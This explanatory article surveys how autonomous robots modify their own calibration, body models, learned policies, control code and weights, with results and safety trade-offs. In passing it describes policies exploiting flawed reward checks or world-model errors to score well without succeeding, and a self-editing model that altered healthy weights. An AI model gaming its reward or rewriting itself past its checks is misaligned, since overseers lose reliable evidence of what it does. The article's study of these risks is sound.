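# Self-modification in autonomous robots: which changes to their own code or goals are desirable

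## What a robot can change about itself

Self-modification in a robot is a lasting change to its software, parameters or goals that the robot itself brings about. Autonomous robots are machines with a body that make some decisions of their own while they act. A driverless underground train does not qualify, since it only runs through a set sequence. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) that independent decision-making usually leads a system to learn, and so to modify itself over time. A robot might correct the number that records where its camera sits, rewrite its planning code, or revise the purpose it serves. Researchers also use the terms "self-evolution" and "self-improvement", and they add the word "recursive" when a robot improves the way it improves.

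Most robots now working in homes do none of this. Developers usually train the learned parts before delivery and then freeze them, as Nguyen, Raha and colleagues note in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026). Frozen robots can still do chores in unfamiliar homes. In autumn 2026 Memo, a home robot from the American company Sunday, folded 1,860 pieces of laundry over 121 sessions in 20 homes that were new to it, without extra training for any of them, as 周 reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026). The Californian company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 unfamiliar homes without adapting it from house to house, and its success rate on whole tasks, such as making a bed, was 56%, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

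The case for self-modification starts with the other 44%. A robot that can't modify itself will probably keep failing in a particular kitchen until its maker sends an update, and meanwhile the kitchen and the robot's joints keep changing.

### A robot that drops cups

Suppose a household robot that clears tables drops one cup in ten. Robots that do this job exist, at least as prototypes. In *ACT-1* (2025), the company Sunday showed its robot Memo clearing a dining table into a dishwasher, which took 68 separate hand movements with 21 objects, including wine glasses. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) works through a case similar to the dropped cups, an arm that keeps missing the same grasp, and shows that where to make the repair depends on the cause of the failure.

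A robot can change its *parameters*, the numbers its programs use, from calibration values to the weights of a neural network. For example, if the robot reaches a centimetre to the left of every cup because someone has knocked its camera, correcting one calibration constant solves the problem.

The grasp itself may instead be at fault. A robot's *policy* is the controller that turns its observations into its next movement, and on most current robots it is a neural network. The policy may close the fingers too high on a tapered cup, or contain no movement for a cup that has begun to slip. Correcting either fault requires changing the network's weights. A person can demonstrate the missing movement, or the robot can find it by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, receives a score for each outcome and shifts its policy towards the actions that score well.

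A robot might rescue a slipping mug by setting it down and gripping it lower, but keep no record of how it did this. Saving that routine as a skill would change the robot's *control software*, the code around its learned models. This software includes skills, memory, prompts, and planning and recovery routines, and many papers call it the "harness". The same behaviour can be stored in control software or in a model's parameters. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a single neural network, so behaviour that engineers once edited line by line is now stored in weights.

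Sometimes the robot practises the wrong thing. It may practise hundreds of grasps on plastic tumblers, which it handles well, and almost none on wet glass. The fix is to change its *learning procedure*, the part that collects experience, proposes changes to the robot and decides which to keep.

A robot's *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes during learning, can also be wrong. To reward a good grasp, it might give 1 if the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues point out that this kind of check is informative for an early policy, which mostly misses the object. A more capable policy may lift faster but squeeze hard enough to damage the cup, and still score 1. Adding a force reading and favouring speed even when cups crack would each change a few lines of the same function, but the first would measure the original intention better, while the second would replace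 it with a different one.

Finally, the robot could change its goals. It might set itself a *sub-goal*, a goal that serves another goal or learning, such as practising on an unbreakable mug overnight. Its *final goal*, the one it pursues for its own sake and judges its other choices by, is clearing tables. Giving up that goal would stop it from dropping cups, but Van Lier and colleagues reserve the setting of final goals for full, human autonomy, well above anything today's robots do.

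Each of these edits could reduce the number of dropped cups, so the number alone is a poor guide to whether an edit was good.

### The robot's state and its two loops

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot at any given time by five components, written s = (π, Φ, M, W, B).

| Symbol | Component | In the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| π | Policy | How the fingers close on a cup |
| Φ | Perception | How camera images become an estimate of where the rim is |
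| M | Memory: skills, stored experience, learned models that predict outcomes | The saved routine for a slipping mug |
| W | Workflow: how the robot divides a task into steps | Glasses first, then plates |
| B | Body, as the software records it: calibration, shape, state of sensors and motors | The camera's position, the wear on a finger pad |

The body entry has no direct counterpart in software agents. The robot gathers experience e, here a day's worth of grasps and drops, and an update rule E turns the old state and the experience into a new state:

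s(τ+1) = E( s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ) )

The counter τ goes up by one with each update. θ stands for the settings of the update rule, such as which drops it learns from and how large a correction it makes. A second, slower rule, θ(τ+1) = F( θ(τ), e(τ) ), can retune those settings. E also splits into one rule for each of the five components, and the five interact. For example, a new skill in memory may be useless until the policy changes to carry it out.

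The reward function and the final goal are not listed separately among the five. In this notation, the learning procedure is part of E and θ, and the measure of success comes from outside, through an objective that the designers write. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the learning procedure as part of the robot's state and lets it take itself as an input, so a change can affect even the test that decides which changes to keep. The paper therefore adds a judge outside the robot that the robot can neither read nor alter.

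The robot runs two loops, and the update equation describes only the slow one. In the fast loop, the robot repeatedly takes in an observation x and the policy returns an action, a = π(x), while all five components stay fixed. The fast controller in *Helix*, an earlier version of Figure's system, issues 200 commands a second, so an hour of clearing tables takes 720,000 commands from one unchanging policy. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months per cycle, the robot changes. Its accumulated experience yields a candidate for the next state, which replaces the old state only if it passes an *acceptance test*, the rule that decides whether the robot keeps a proposed change.

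Nguyen and colleagues propose that the slow loop maximize a total over the robot's lifetime. For each interval between updates, the total adds the usefulness of everything the robot did and subtracts two penalties. The first grows when the body or policy changes faster than anyone can verify the changes, as it would if the cup robot retrained its grasp twenty times in a night without touching a cup. The second grows when the robot loses an ability it used to have. For example, practice on mugs alone may ruin the way it holds plates. Two weights set the balance between adapting and retaining, and updates further in the future count for less. Safety is a constraint rather than a third penalty to trade against the rest, so every state along the way must lie within a safe set.

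### Whose change, and does it last?

A robot can improve during a task without modifying itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's general-purpose model controlled robots on twelve benchmarks. The model's weights never changed, each test began in a fresh session, and nothing passed from one attempt to the next. Within an attempt, though, the model often detected a failed action and tried another way. With ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate on RoboDojo, a set of two-armed manipulation tasks, roughly tripled. A robot that succeeds this way may well need just as many tries the next time it does the same task.

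A *retained change* persists after the task in which the robot made it, so later behaviour builds on it. Zhou and colleagues apply the same test and do not count improvement from replanning, because it ends with the episode. Luo and colleagues also exclude Rapid Motor Adaptation, a technique that infers current conditions from the last few moments of movement and keeps nothing.

Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, use a narrower definition. They count retuning a model's parameters only as adaptation, so a retrained grasp would not qualify as self-evolution. A robot evolves itself when it alters the system that produces its behaviour, such as the organisation of its memory, the tasks it sets itself or the architecture of its models. They know of no robot that does all of this together. The broader definition, which includes such retraining, seems better for judging what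 to permit, since a badly retrained grasp can injure someone just as a badly rewritten planner can.

It also matters who made the change. Sunday published its ACT-1 model in November 2025 and previewed the successor, ACT-2, in July 2026. The Memo robots in the 20 homes ran ACT-2. That was a lasting change to what Memo does, but the company made it. Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-made only if it responds to the robot's own experience, it persists, and the robot has some mechanism of its own for starting it. They accept human feedback as experience. Zhou and colleagues are stricter, and place a robot at L0, the lowest of their six levels, if its lasting changes depend on people stepping in or labelling outcomes.

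The more permissive line fits ordinary cases better. If an owner shows the robot how to hold a mug and the robot's own learning procedure turns the demonstration into a new grasp, the robot has modified itself. If an engineer collects the same demonstration, retrains the policy and sends it out overnight, the maker has modified the robot. GPT-6-Astra is a case in between. Before its tests, it studied demonstrations of each task and wrote a lasting package of notes and code for later use, but the researchers supplied the demonstrations and chose when it did this. This comes closest to what Nguyen and colleagues call passive self-evolution, which is triggered by outside data and control, while the robot itself initiates active self-evolution. In *indirect self-modification*, a robot brings about a change without editing itself, for example by asking its owner to install an update.

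### Why cups are harder than code

Coding agents already modify their own code in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a digital precedent that Luo and colleagues discuss, and automatic tests score each new version. A failed version wastes some computing time, and a saved copy restores the previous one. Robots can't fully rely on such tests or saved copies, and their failures can waste more than computing time.

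A robot often cannot tell whether it succeeded. It sees only part of the scene, through noisy sensors, and has no automatic test for whether the cup is whole. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2,197 manipulation attempts on which the best of 13 vision-language models (networks that read images and text) reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at recognising success. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing earns 0.5. If the cup robot dropped one cup in ten and used such a detector, equally accurate on successes and failures, only about a quarter of the drops it flagged would be real. A learning procedure that relied on those flags would mostly try to repair grasps that had worked.

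Trials are also slow. When the GPT-6-Astra team ran the model on a real humanoid, a single manipulation trial took over an hour, according to Luo and colleagues, and on other robots overheating motors and protective stops cut trials short. The team found that allowing more steps improved success in simulation, but that this benefit largely disappeared on hardware because of safety, mechanical and time limits. Detecting an improvement also takes many trials. To show that a new grasp halves the drop rate from 10% to 5%, the robot would need to handle more than 400 cups with each version (at 5% significance and 80% power). In a household that uses thirty cups a day, the comparison would take about a month.

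Over that month the finger pads wear and the calibration drifts, so the last grasps test a slightly different robot from the first ones. Luo and colleagues write in their account of physical limits that practice changes the conditions of practice, and a gain may not carry over to a replacement gripper. Simulation avoids the wear and allows thousands of trials, but it omits some of the physical effects that determine whether a wet glass slips.

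Some damage is permanent, since restoring a robot's earlier software does not mend a cup it has broken. Zhou and colleagues add that robots often work beside people, so a faulty update can do harm before any test catches it. The same error that makes a robot break a saucer can make it spill hot coffee on someone.

Whether a robot can reliably make a change to itself, given poor evidence and few trials, is a separate question from whether people should want it to. Van Lier and colleagues argue that even a robot closely aligned with human values might learn behaviour that people find unacceptable. They argue that acceptability depends on whether the risk of harm that remains after every precaution is limited and justified, and whether people can revise their assessment of that risk later. An owner may want a robot that teaches itself to hold wet glass, but robots may not yet be able to learn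 this without breaking many glasses. A robot could learn with near-perfect reliability to leave every cup on the table, but its owner presumably wouldn't want that.

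## Adjusting calibration, body models and learned control

Recalibration is the narrowest change a robot can make to itself. Suppose someone has knocked the camera on the robot that clears tables. The robot moves its hand through a series of poses. For each pose i, its software predicts where the hand should appear in the image, f(q_i, φ), from the joint angles q_i and the stored calibration constants φ. The hand actually appears at p_i. The robot then looks for the constants that make the total squared error as small as possible,

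Σ_i ‖ p_i − f(q_i, φ) ‖²

and stores them in place of the old ones. Its grasps and its purpose stay as they were.

If a robot calibrates itself using poses that are all alike, a knocked camera and a bent wrist can produce the same errors, and the robot may correct the wrong one. The problem is worse when the robot adjusts its *body model*, the software's full description of its shape, joints and sensors, because many different faults can explain the same few readings.

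### Recovering from damage

In 2006 a four-legged robot at Cornell University worked out its own shape without seeing itself. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint to report its angle, and two tilt sensors. Its designers did not tell it how its limbs fitted together. The robot found out in five steps:

1. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its software produced 15 candidate body models, each a different arrangement of limbs that might explain the readings.
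3. The software searched for a movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software revised the candidates to fit the new readings as well.
5. After 16 such cycles, the software used the most accurate candidate as a simulator, searched it for a way of walking forwards, and sent the result to the motors.

When part of a leg came off, the readings stopped matching the model and the cycle began again. The new model had a shorter leg, and the software found a gait to suit it. Earlier robots that recovered by physical trial and error had needed hundreds or thousands of tests. The choice of movements also mattered, as the software found the right arrangement of limbs less often when it used 16 random movements and the same computing effort.

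The method could still produce a wrong answer. After damage, the software could change only the lengths of the limbs, so it would probably have modeled a slipping motor as a short leg too. The robot also had no access to its true shape and could only check whether its fifteen candidate models matched one another. They could all match and still be wrong; over 30 runs, the rank correlation between their disagreement and their real error was 0.425.

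*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined its gait. Before it walked, a program used a simulator to build a map of good gaits. The program sorted gaits into cells by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. It repeatedly copied a randomly chosen gait from the map, altered it slightly, simulated it and kept the new version if its cell was empty or held a slower gait. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

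A damaged robot searches this map by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding a good option in few trials. It tries a promising gait, measures its speed and revises its predictions for all the others. After t trials, the predicted speed of gait x is

μ_t(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (m − P(χ))

Here P(x) is the speed the map predicts for gait x, m lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and P(χ) lists the map's predictions for those gaits. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tried gait, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the tried gaits, plus an allowance for measurement noise. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. If noise is negligible, the prediction for a neighbouring gait with a similarity of 0.8 falls from 0.28 to 0.28 + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.30) = 0.08. One bad trial therefore makes the robot less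 likely to try similar gaits that rely on the broken leg.

When choosing the next gait to try, the program favours those whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

| Damage | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by search (m/s, median) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
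| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across these four cases, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Without the map, the same kind of search found no working gait when Cully and colleagues ran it directly on the 36 numbers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor called reset-free trial and error, which also uses a precomputed map but doesn't require anyone to return the robot to its starting point between trials. Many legged robots can now adapt without a search, because their developers train the policy in simulation on many variations of the body and the ground so that it can adjust as the robot walks. Rapid Motor Adaptation works this way and makes no lasting change. Where a lasting correction is necessary, Nguyen and colleagues point to learned models of the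 body's geometry and dynamics, which the robot updates from its own joint sensors.

### Retraining the controller on the job

A map of all the ways to fold a shirt would be hard to build. For tasks like this, the policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Improving it after delivery usually means more training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π*0.6* how the company Physical Intelligence does this with a method called RECAP.

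The robot first attempts the task many times. A person labels each outcome, and an expert may take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. These records then train a *value function*, a second network that looks at the scene and estimates how far the robot is from finishing. From those estimates the software computes the *advantage* of each recorded action, which measures how much better it was than the robot's usual behaviour:

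A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

V(o_t) is the value of what the robot observes at step t, r is the reward at each step, and N is the number of steps considered. For example, if the reward is −1 per step and the value function predicts 40 more steps, then predicts only 20 more after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 20 + 40 = 10. The robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot drops the shirt, the predicted number of remaining steps goes up and the advantage turns negative.

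Finally, the policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks whether each action had a high advantage. In use, the software sets that input to "high" so that the policy produces the kind of action that was marked "high" in training. The policy can therefore learn from clumsy attempts, which a method that copies successes would mostly discard.

RECAP more than doubled the hourly completion rate on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. Physical Intelligence used it to run one robot that made espresso for 13 hours and another that folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But people supplied the labels and corrections, which puts RECAP at L0 on Zhou and colleagues' scale of autonomy. A robot's behavior can also influence which corrections it gets.

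RECAP also retrains the whole network, so it is hard to tell which behaviours besides making espresso have changed. The alternative is to leave the large model unchanged and train a small module that adjusts its output. Nguyen and colleagues report that changes after deployment increasingly take this form, because a small module is easier to remove.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACCRUE*, put two small networks on top of a base model. The base model proposes a short sequence of movements ã. One of the small networks, the *actor*, refines it into a, and the other, the *critic*, predicts how well the refined sequence will turn out, Q. Training adjusts the actor to minimise

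−Q(s, a, ã) + β ‖ a − ã ‖²

where s is the state that the robot's cameras and joints report. The second term penalises departures from the base model's proposal. On real hardware Kim and colleagues set β to 10, a hundred times its value in simulation, because they wanted the robot to stay close to the base model's movements during physical contact. A maker could use β in the same way to keep a home robot near behaviour that it has already tested, although a penalty only discourages large departures and doesn't forbid them.

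### Learning the next task without losing the last

Earlier methods of this kind start with a new actor and critic for every task, so the robot has to learn each one from scratch. ACCRUE reuses both networks from one task to the next. This is faster but risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learned on an old one.

In simulated sequences of three assembly tasks, the base model succeeded 68.7% of the time without any practice. An actor that simply kept learning from task to task learned each task well while practising it, but by the end it had lost all of the benefit and succeeded 68.5% of the time.

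ACCRUE guards against this with a small sample of old attempts. Before a new task begins, the software records what the current actor does in each saved situation. During training, it penalises the actor for drifting from those records. The critic learns only from the new task, because a few saved attempts are too little evidence for it to score old tasks reliably, and bad scores would push the actor the wrong way. With this protection, final success in the same simulated tasks rose to 91.7%. Saving 100 attempts per task worked better than saving 10, and slightly better than saving 200.

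On a real arm, Kim and colleagues ran one sequence of three insertion tasks and one of five assemblies. Carrying the networks over cut practice time on later tasks by between 31.0% and 68.5% compared with starting afresh. The arm also succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials on every earlier task. That is encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate like that of the cup robot, which drops one cup in ten. Even an arm that succeeds in all 20 could have a true failure rate of nearly 14% (at 95% confidence).

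The setting was also easier than a kitchen because all the tasks were assembly, each attempt began with the part already in the gripper, and an operator labelled the outcomes. Engineers retrained the base model on new human demonstrations before each task, so it stayed frozen only while the arm practised. In simulation, keeping a separate copy of the small networks for each task did about as well as ACCRUE's shared pair, at 91.9%. Separate copies may be simpler for a robot with a short list of chores, since a new skill then can't overwrite an old one.

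### When practice stops helping

Both methods rely on people to judge or correct the robot. Letting the robot gather its own data would take less human work, but it has been less effective than its supporters hoped. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested several methods on seven simulated and real tasks. Data that the robot collected alone improved performance by about 10%, and collecting more human data often helped much more. Luo and colleagues add that such gains level off and can reverse.

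A likely reason is that a robot left to itself mostly repeats what it already does. Someone or something must also put the cup back on the table after each attempt and judge whether the attempt worked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that if this resetting and judging is unreliable, collecting more data may simply add repetitive, mislabelled or dangerous examples. But Mirchandani and colleagues studied imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behaviour, so their result may be less discouraging for methods such as RECAP that also learn from failures.

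Data that a robot collects itself may be more useful than human demonstrations for predicting failures. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model generated instructions based on what was on the table, such as stacking one object on another, and a robot arm tried to carry them out for up to eight hours without supervision. The researchers used the recordings to train a *world model*, here a network that predicts future camera images from the robot's movements. Human demonstrations mostly show success, while the arm's own attempts included slips, collisions and missed grasps. A model trained on six hours of these attempts predicted such events better than one trained on six hours of demonstrations. Training a policy inside the world model then improved the policy's success rate on the real arm by up to 65%.

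A policy could learn to exploit the mistakes of the model it practises in. Yin and colleagues note that video models still get contact wrong, for example by showing two objects where the gripper grasped one, and that even small errors can make reinforcement learning unstable. If a video model lets a cup stick to the fingers too readily, a loose grip will score well in simulation but drop the real cup. A rising score in the robot's own simulator is therefore weak evidence for keeping a change.

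Preventing forgetting does not keep a robot safe either. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested eight learning methods on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks kept changing. One was an ant-like robot that lost and regained legs and had to stay under a speed limit. Another was an arm that had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. To reduce forgetting they used *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

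L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i after learning the old task, F_i estimates how much the old behaviour depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes most strongly for the weights with the highest F_i.

| Method | Ant: forgetting | Ant: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
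| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| With protection against forgetting | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| With that protection and a penalty for unsafe acts | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

The ant forgot less but broke the speed limit more. Results varied so much between runs that the rise from 9,181 to 11,062 may be chance, and on a third robot the figure fell slightly. Still, there is no sign that better memory makes the robots safer. This may be because the penalty in the formula protects any old behaviour, including speeding if that was how the ant earned its reward. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, likewise found that an agent with this protection ignored safety to get more reward.

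Penalising unsafe acts directly worked much better for the ant, but it made the arm so cautious that it failed at most of its tasks. Coursey and colleagues also saw violations jump when the arm switched tasks under a method that enforces safety limits, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. If real robots behave the same way, they most need watching in the first hours after they start learning something new.

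### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, an optimisation algorithm computes the new weights. Fan, He and colleagues removed that step in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave a 27-billion-parameter language model its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics problems, and let it run itself a limited number of times. The software blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to reason about what was wrong and write code to change the weights.

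The model found that it often ran out of space before finishing an answer. Its best edit increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and the model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit came from one of eight sessions in which the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model could submit it. In five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit and remained unchanged. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

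Smaller models did badly. One with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show that it now failed the problems it used to get right. A robot would make the same mistake if it tested a new grip only on the cups it usually drops.

Fan and colleagues also had the 27-billion-parameter model repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten part of one weight matrix with noise. The model found the faulty matrix, and its repair raised the copy's score from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the faulty matrix would have raised the score to 55.0%, but the model also altered 19 healthy matrices, which lowered it by 22 points.

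The paper suggests that robots could work with fixed weights and rewrite themselves between tasks, but they would lack the evidence that made this possible in mathematics. Fan and colleagues compared each edited model with the original on the same problems with the same random numbers, and the final evaluation used 3,920 answers from each. A robot can't put the same wet glass back in exactly the same position thousands of times. Even with their much better tests, Fan and colleagues want every self-edited model to undergo a safety evaluation and get a person's confirmation before anyone uses it.

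### Why a wrong body model is still dangerous

Changes to calibration, body models and learned control are the easiest self-modifications to endorse. A robot that corrects a one-centimetre camera error without telling anyone is doing roughly what a bathroom scale does when it zeroes itself. The purpose of such changes is narrow and usually one the owner shares, such as reaching a cup, walking despite a broken leg or dropping fewer objects. Success can often be measured with a ruler or a count of dropped cups. If a new policy turns out worse, the robot can usually reload the old one, and removing a small module is even easier.

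Reloading an earlier version works less well for a body model. If the arm has bent, the old model no longer matches it, so restoring that model introduces a different error.

A bad body model can also make its own errors hard to detect, because the robot uses it to work out where its hand is, how close it is to a person and how much force to expect on contact. With a 70-centimetre arm, an error of two degrees at the shoulder puts the hand about 2.4 centimetres from where the software places it. When a bad policy makes the robot drop a cup, someone hears it fall, but a robot with a bad body model could press a hot mug against someone's fingers and record a correct handover. Nguyen and colleagues find that existing safeguards largely overlook updates to the body model. They also find no explicit rule against losing safety-critical skills.

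Successful adaptation can also be undesirable. If a heavy humanoid learns to compensate for a cracked knee, its owner may not notice the crack until the knee gives way on the stairs. A legged rover on another planet should still adapt to losing a leg, because nobody can repair it.

It seems reasonable to let a service robot make small calibration changes by itself, provided it checks them against something independent of its body model, such as a marker at a known position on its charging dock. A large correction probably means something has broken. In a home, the robot should then stop and report the damage before learning to work around it.

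## Rewriting skills, memory and control code

A robot can also improve through changes to the control software around its learned models, while the models themselves stay the same. A *coding agent*, a large language model that can read files, run programs and look at images, can write those changes. The agent usually runs on a computer outside the robot's body and serves as a learning procedure.

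Language models have written robot programs for several years, mostly without learning anything from the result. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey, compares 30 such systems by whether they use feedback from failures, keep a memory and search among alternative programs. At least 13 do none of these things and start from nothing each time they write a program.

### From a dropped cup to a patch

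Suppose the robot that clears tables drops a tapered cup. A system that repairs its own code goes through something like this:

```
run the task, recording images, commands and results at each step
if the task fails:
    find the earliest step that went wrong
    write a patch for the code behind that step
    rerun the failed case, and some new ones, with the patch
    if the patched code does better:
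        store it, with a note on when to use it
    otherwise:
        keep the old code
```

The recording shows that the camera found the cup and that the arm went where the code sent it. The fingers closed near the rim, and the gap between them shrank to nothing as the arm rose. The agent therefore leaves the vision code alone and changes the line that sets the height of the grip:

```
- grip_height = 0.80 * cup_height
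+ grip_height = 0.45 * cup_height
```

If the robot can now hold the cup it dropped and a few others in new positions, it stores the new line and notes that it applies to tapered cups. The policy's weights don't change, but the next grasp starts lower.

Finding the faulty step is often harder than fixing it. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The recording showed that the vision code had worked but the route planner kept returning an error. The code was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the margin the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. The agent wrote a routine that tries approaching from other directions and saved it as a skill.

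Most of ASPIRE's improvement came from its step-by-step records and reruns. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with rearranged objects and reworded instructions, the agent succeeded 14% of the time without them and 62% with them. Having the agent try several different programs, instead of patching a single one, raised the success rate to 72%.

### Results in simulation

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, almost complete freedom over a simulated arm. After each attempt, the agent looked at camera images and a log, named the most important fault and wrote a new controller. It reached 100% success at lifting a cube after three calls to the model and at putting a can in a bin after two, though these rates rest on only 4 and 20 repeat trials, respectively. It reached 91% at stacking one cube on another after 20 versions.

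Adjusting a few settings would not have fixed some of these faults. The code for finding the can looked for something silver, but the can appeared red in the camera image. Once the agent had corrected the colour, the arm headed for the bin, because the code averaged the positions of all red pixels and the bin had a small red marker. The agent then made the code use only the largest red patch. In the stacking task, it traced errors of 5 to 8 centimetres to mistakes in the geometry that converts image positions into positions in space, including a wrong sign. It also worked out that the last 9% of stacks failed because the fingers knocked the lower cube, but it never solved this. Kumar compared the agent only with another agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, which failed to produce a working controller for any of the three tasks in the same number of rounds.

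*RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot's policy and has an agent build code around it. At first, the code passes the policy's commands straight to the motors. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, studies recordings of practice attempts and revises the code up to five times. A revision replaces the current version only if it scores higher on the practice attempts. Average success across ten pairings of a policy with a benchmark rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in scenes the agent had not practised on, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. All tests were in simulation, and one benchmark gives partial credit.

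The starting figures are low partly because several of the policies faced a robot or a benchmark that they had never trained on. One policy, X-VLA, told the gripper of a simulated WidowX arm to stay open at every step, so the agent stopped using the policy and wrote its own picking program. Wu and colleagues also compared the rewritten code with a version of the same policy that had received extra training on each benchmark:

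| X-VLA tested on | Policy alone | With rewritten code | Policy retrained for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2% | 72.5% | 32.1% |
| WidowX, new scenes | 0% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| WidowX, new tasks | 0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The code performed better in three of the four comparisons. A full round of five revisions cost less than $150 on average and needed no human demonstrations. But on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks that another policy had already learned, the new code made almost no difference in new scenes (27.9% before and 27.8% after).

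Some of the patches made the robot gentler. One policy drove the arm into a juice carton and kept pushing until the carton tipped over. The agent's code compares the commanded movement with the actual movement and lifts the arm clear when the two stop matching. The agent also designed memories for the robot to fill in as it works. One records how far up an object the fingers closed when they successfully lifted it. Closing 18% of the way up a carrot failed to lift it, while closing 45% of the way up worked for both a carrot and an aubergine.

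ASPIRE stores its repairs as short notes that describe the failure, when the fix applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. A second agent must reproduce the fix before the note enters a shared library. Lu and colleagues compared ASPIRE with CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent that writes a fresh program for every test scene and can retry. In simulation, ASPIRE had a 92% success rate at passing an object between two arms, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0. With a library built from 90 short tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of attempts at new, longer tasks without debugging, while CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 4%.

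These results depend heavily on the agent's language model. On one set of ten tasks, with everything else unchanged, the success rate ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks.

### Results on real robots

Much less evidence comes from physical robots. Lu and colleagues took three skills that ASPIRE had discovered on a simulated arm and gave them to a coding agent programming a real two-armed robot of a different make. The skills served as advice, and the agent still had to write and debug its own programs.

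| Task on the real robot | Successes without the skill | Successes with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The skills also reduced debugging. With the skill, the agent processed 6.6 million tokens (pieces of text) before its first success with the can, compared with 61.9 million without the skill.

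The same kind of robot then learned to solve a Rubik's Cube without simulation. Its first attempt was still unfinished after almost 51 minutes. It solved the cube on its second and third attempts, and the average time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3. All three attempts took place in one continuous session with GPT-6 Astra, and the model could still read the earlier attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them and how much from the skills the model wrote down. A person provided the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene.

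Code from simulation can also affect a real robot's learned models. In *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired control software in simulation. That software then ran on a real robot, a Unitree G1-D, and collected the demonstrations used to train the robot's policy.

Unitree, the Chinese company that makes that robot, wants to automate much more of this work. In October 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, presented a project called Unitree Rehearsal. According to Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides*, AI agents will search for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best results will then go to real robots, and a separate evaluation system will score them for the next round, with human input where necessary. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* also reports that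 people will still give feedback and assess performance, although Unitree aims to automate as much as possible.

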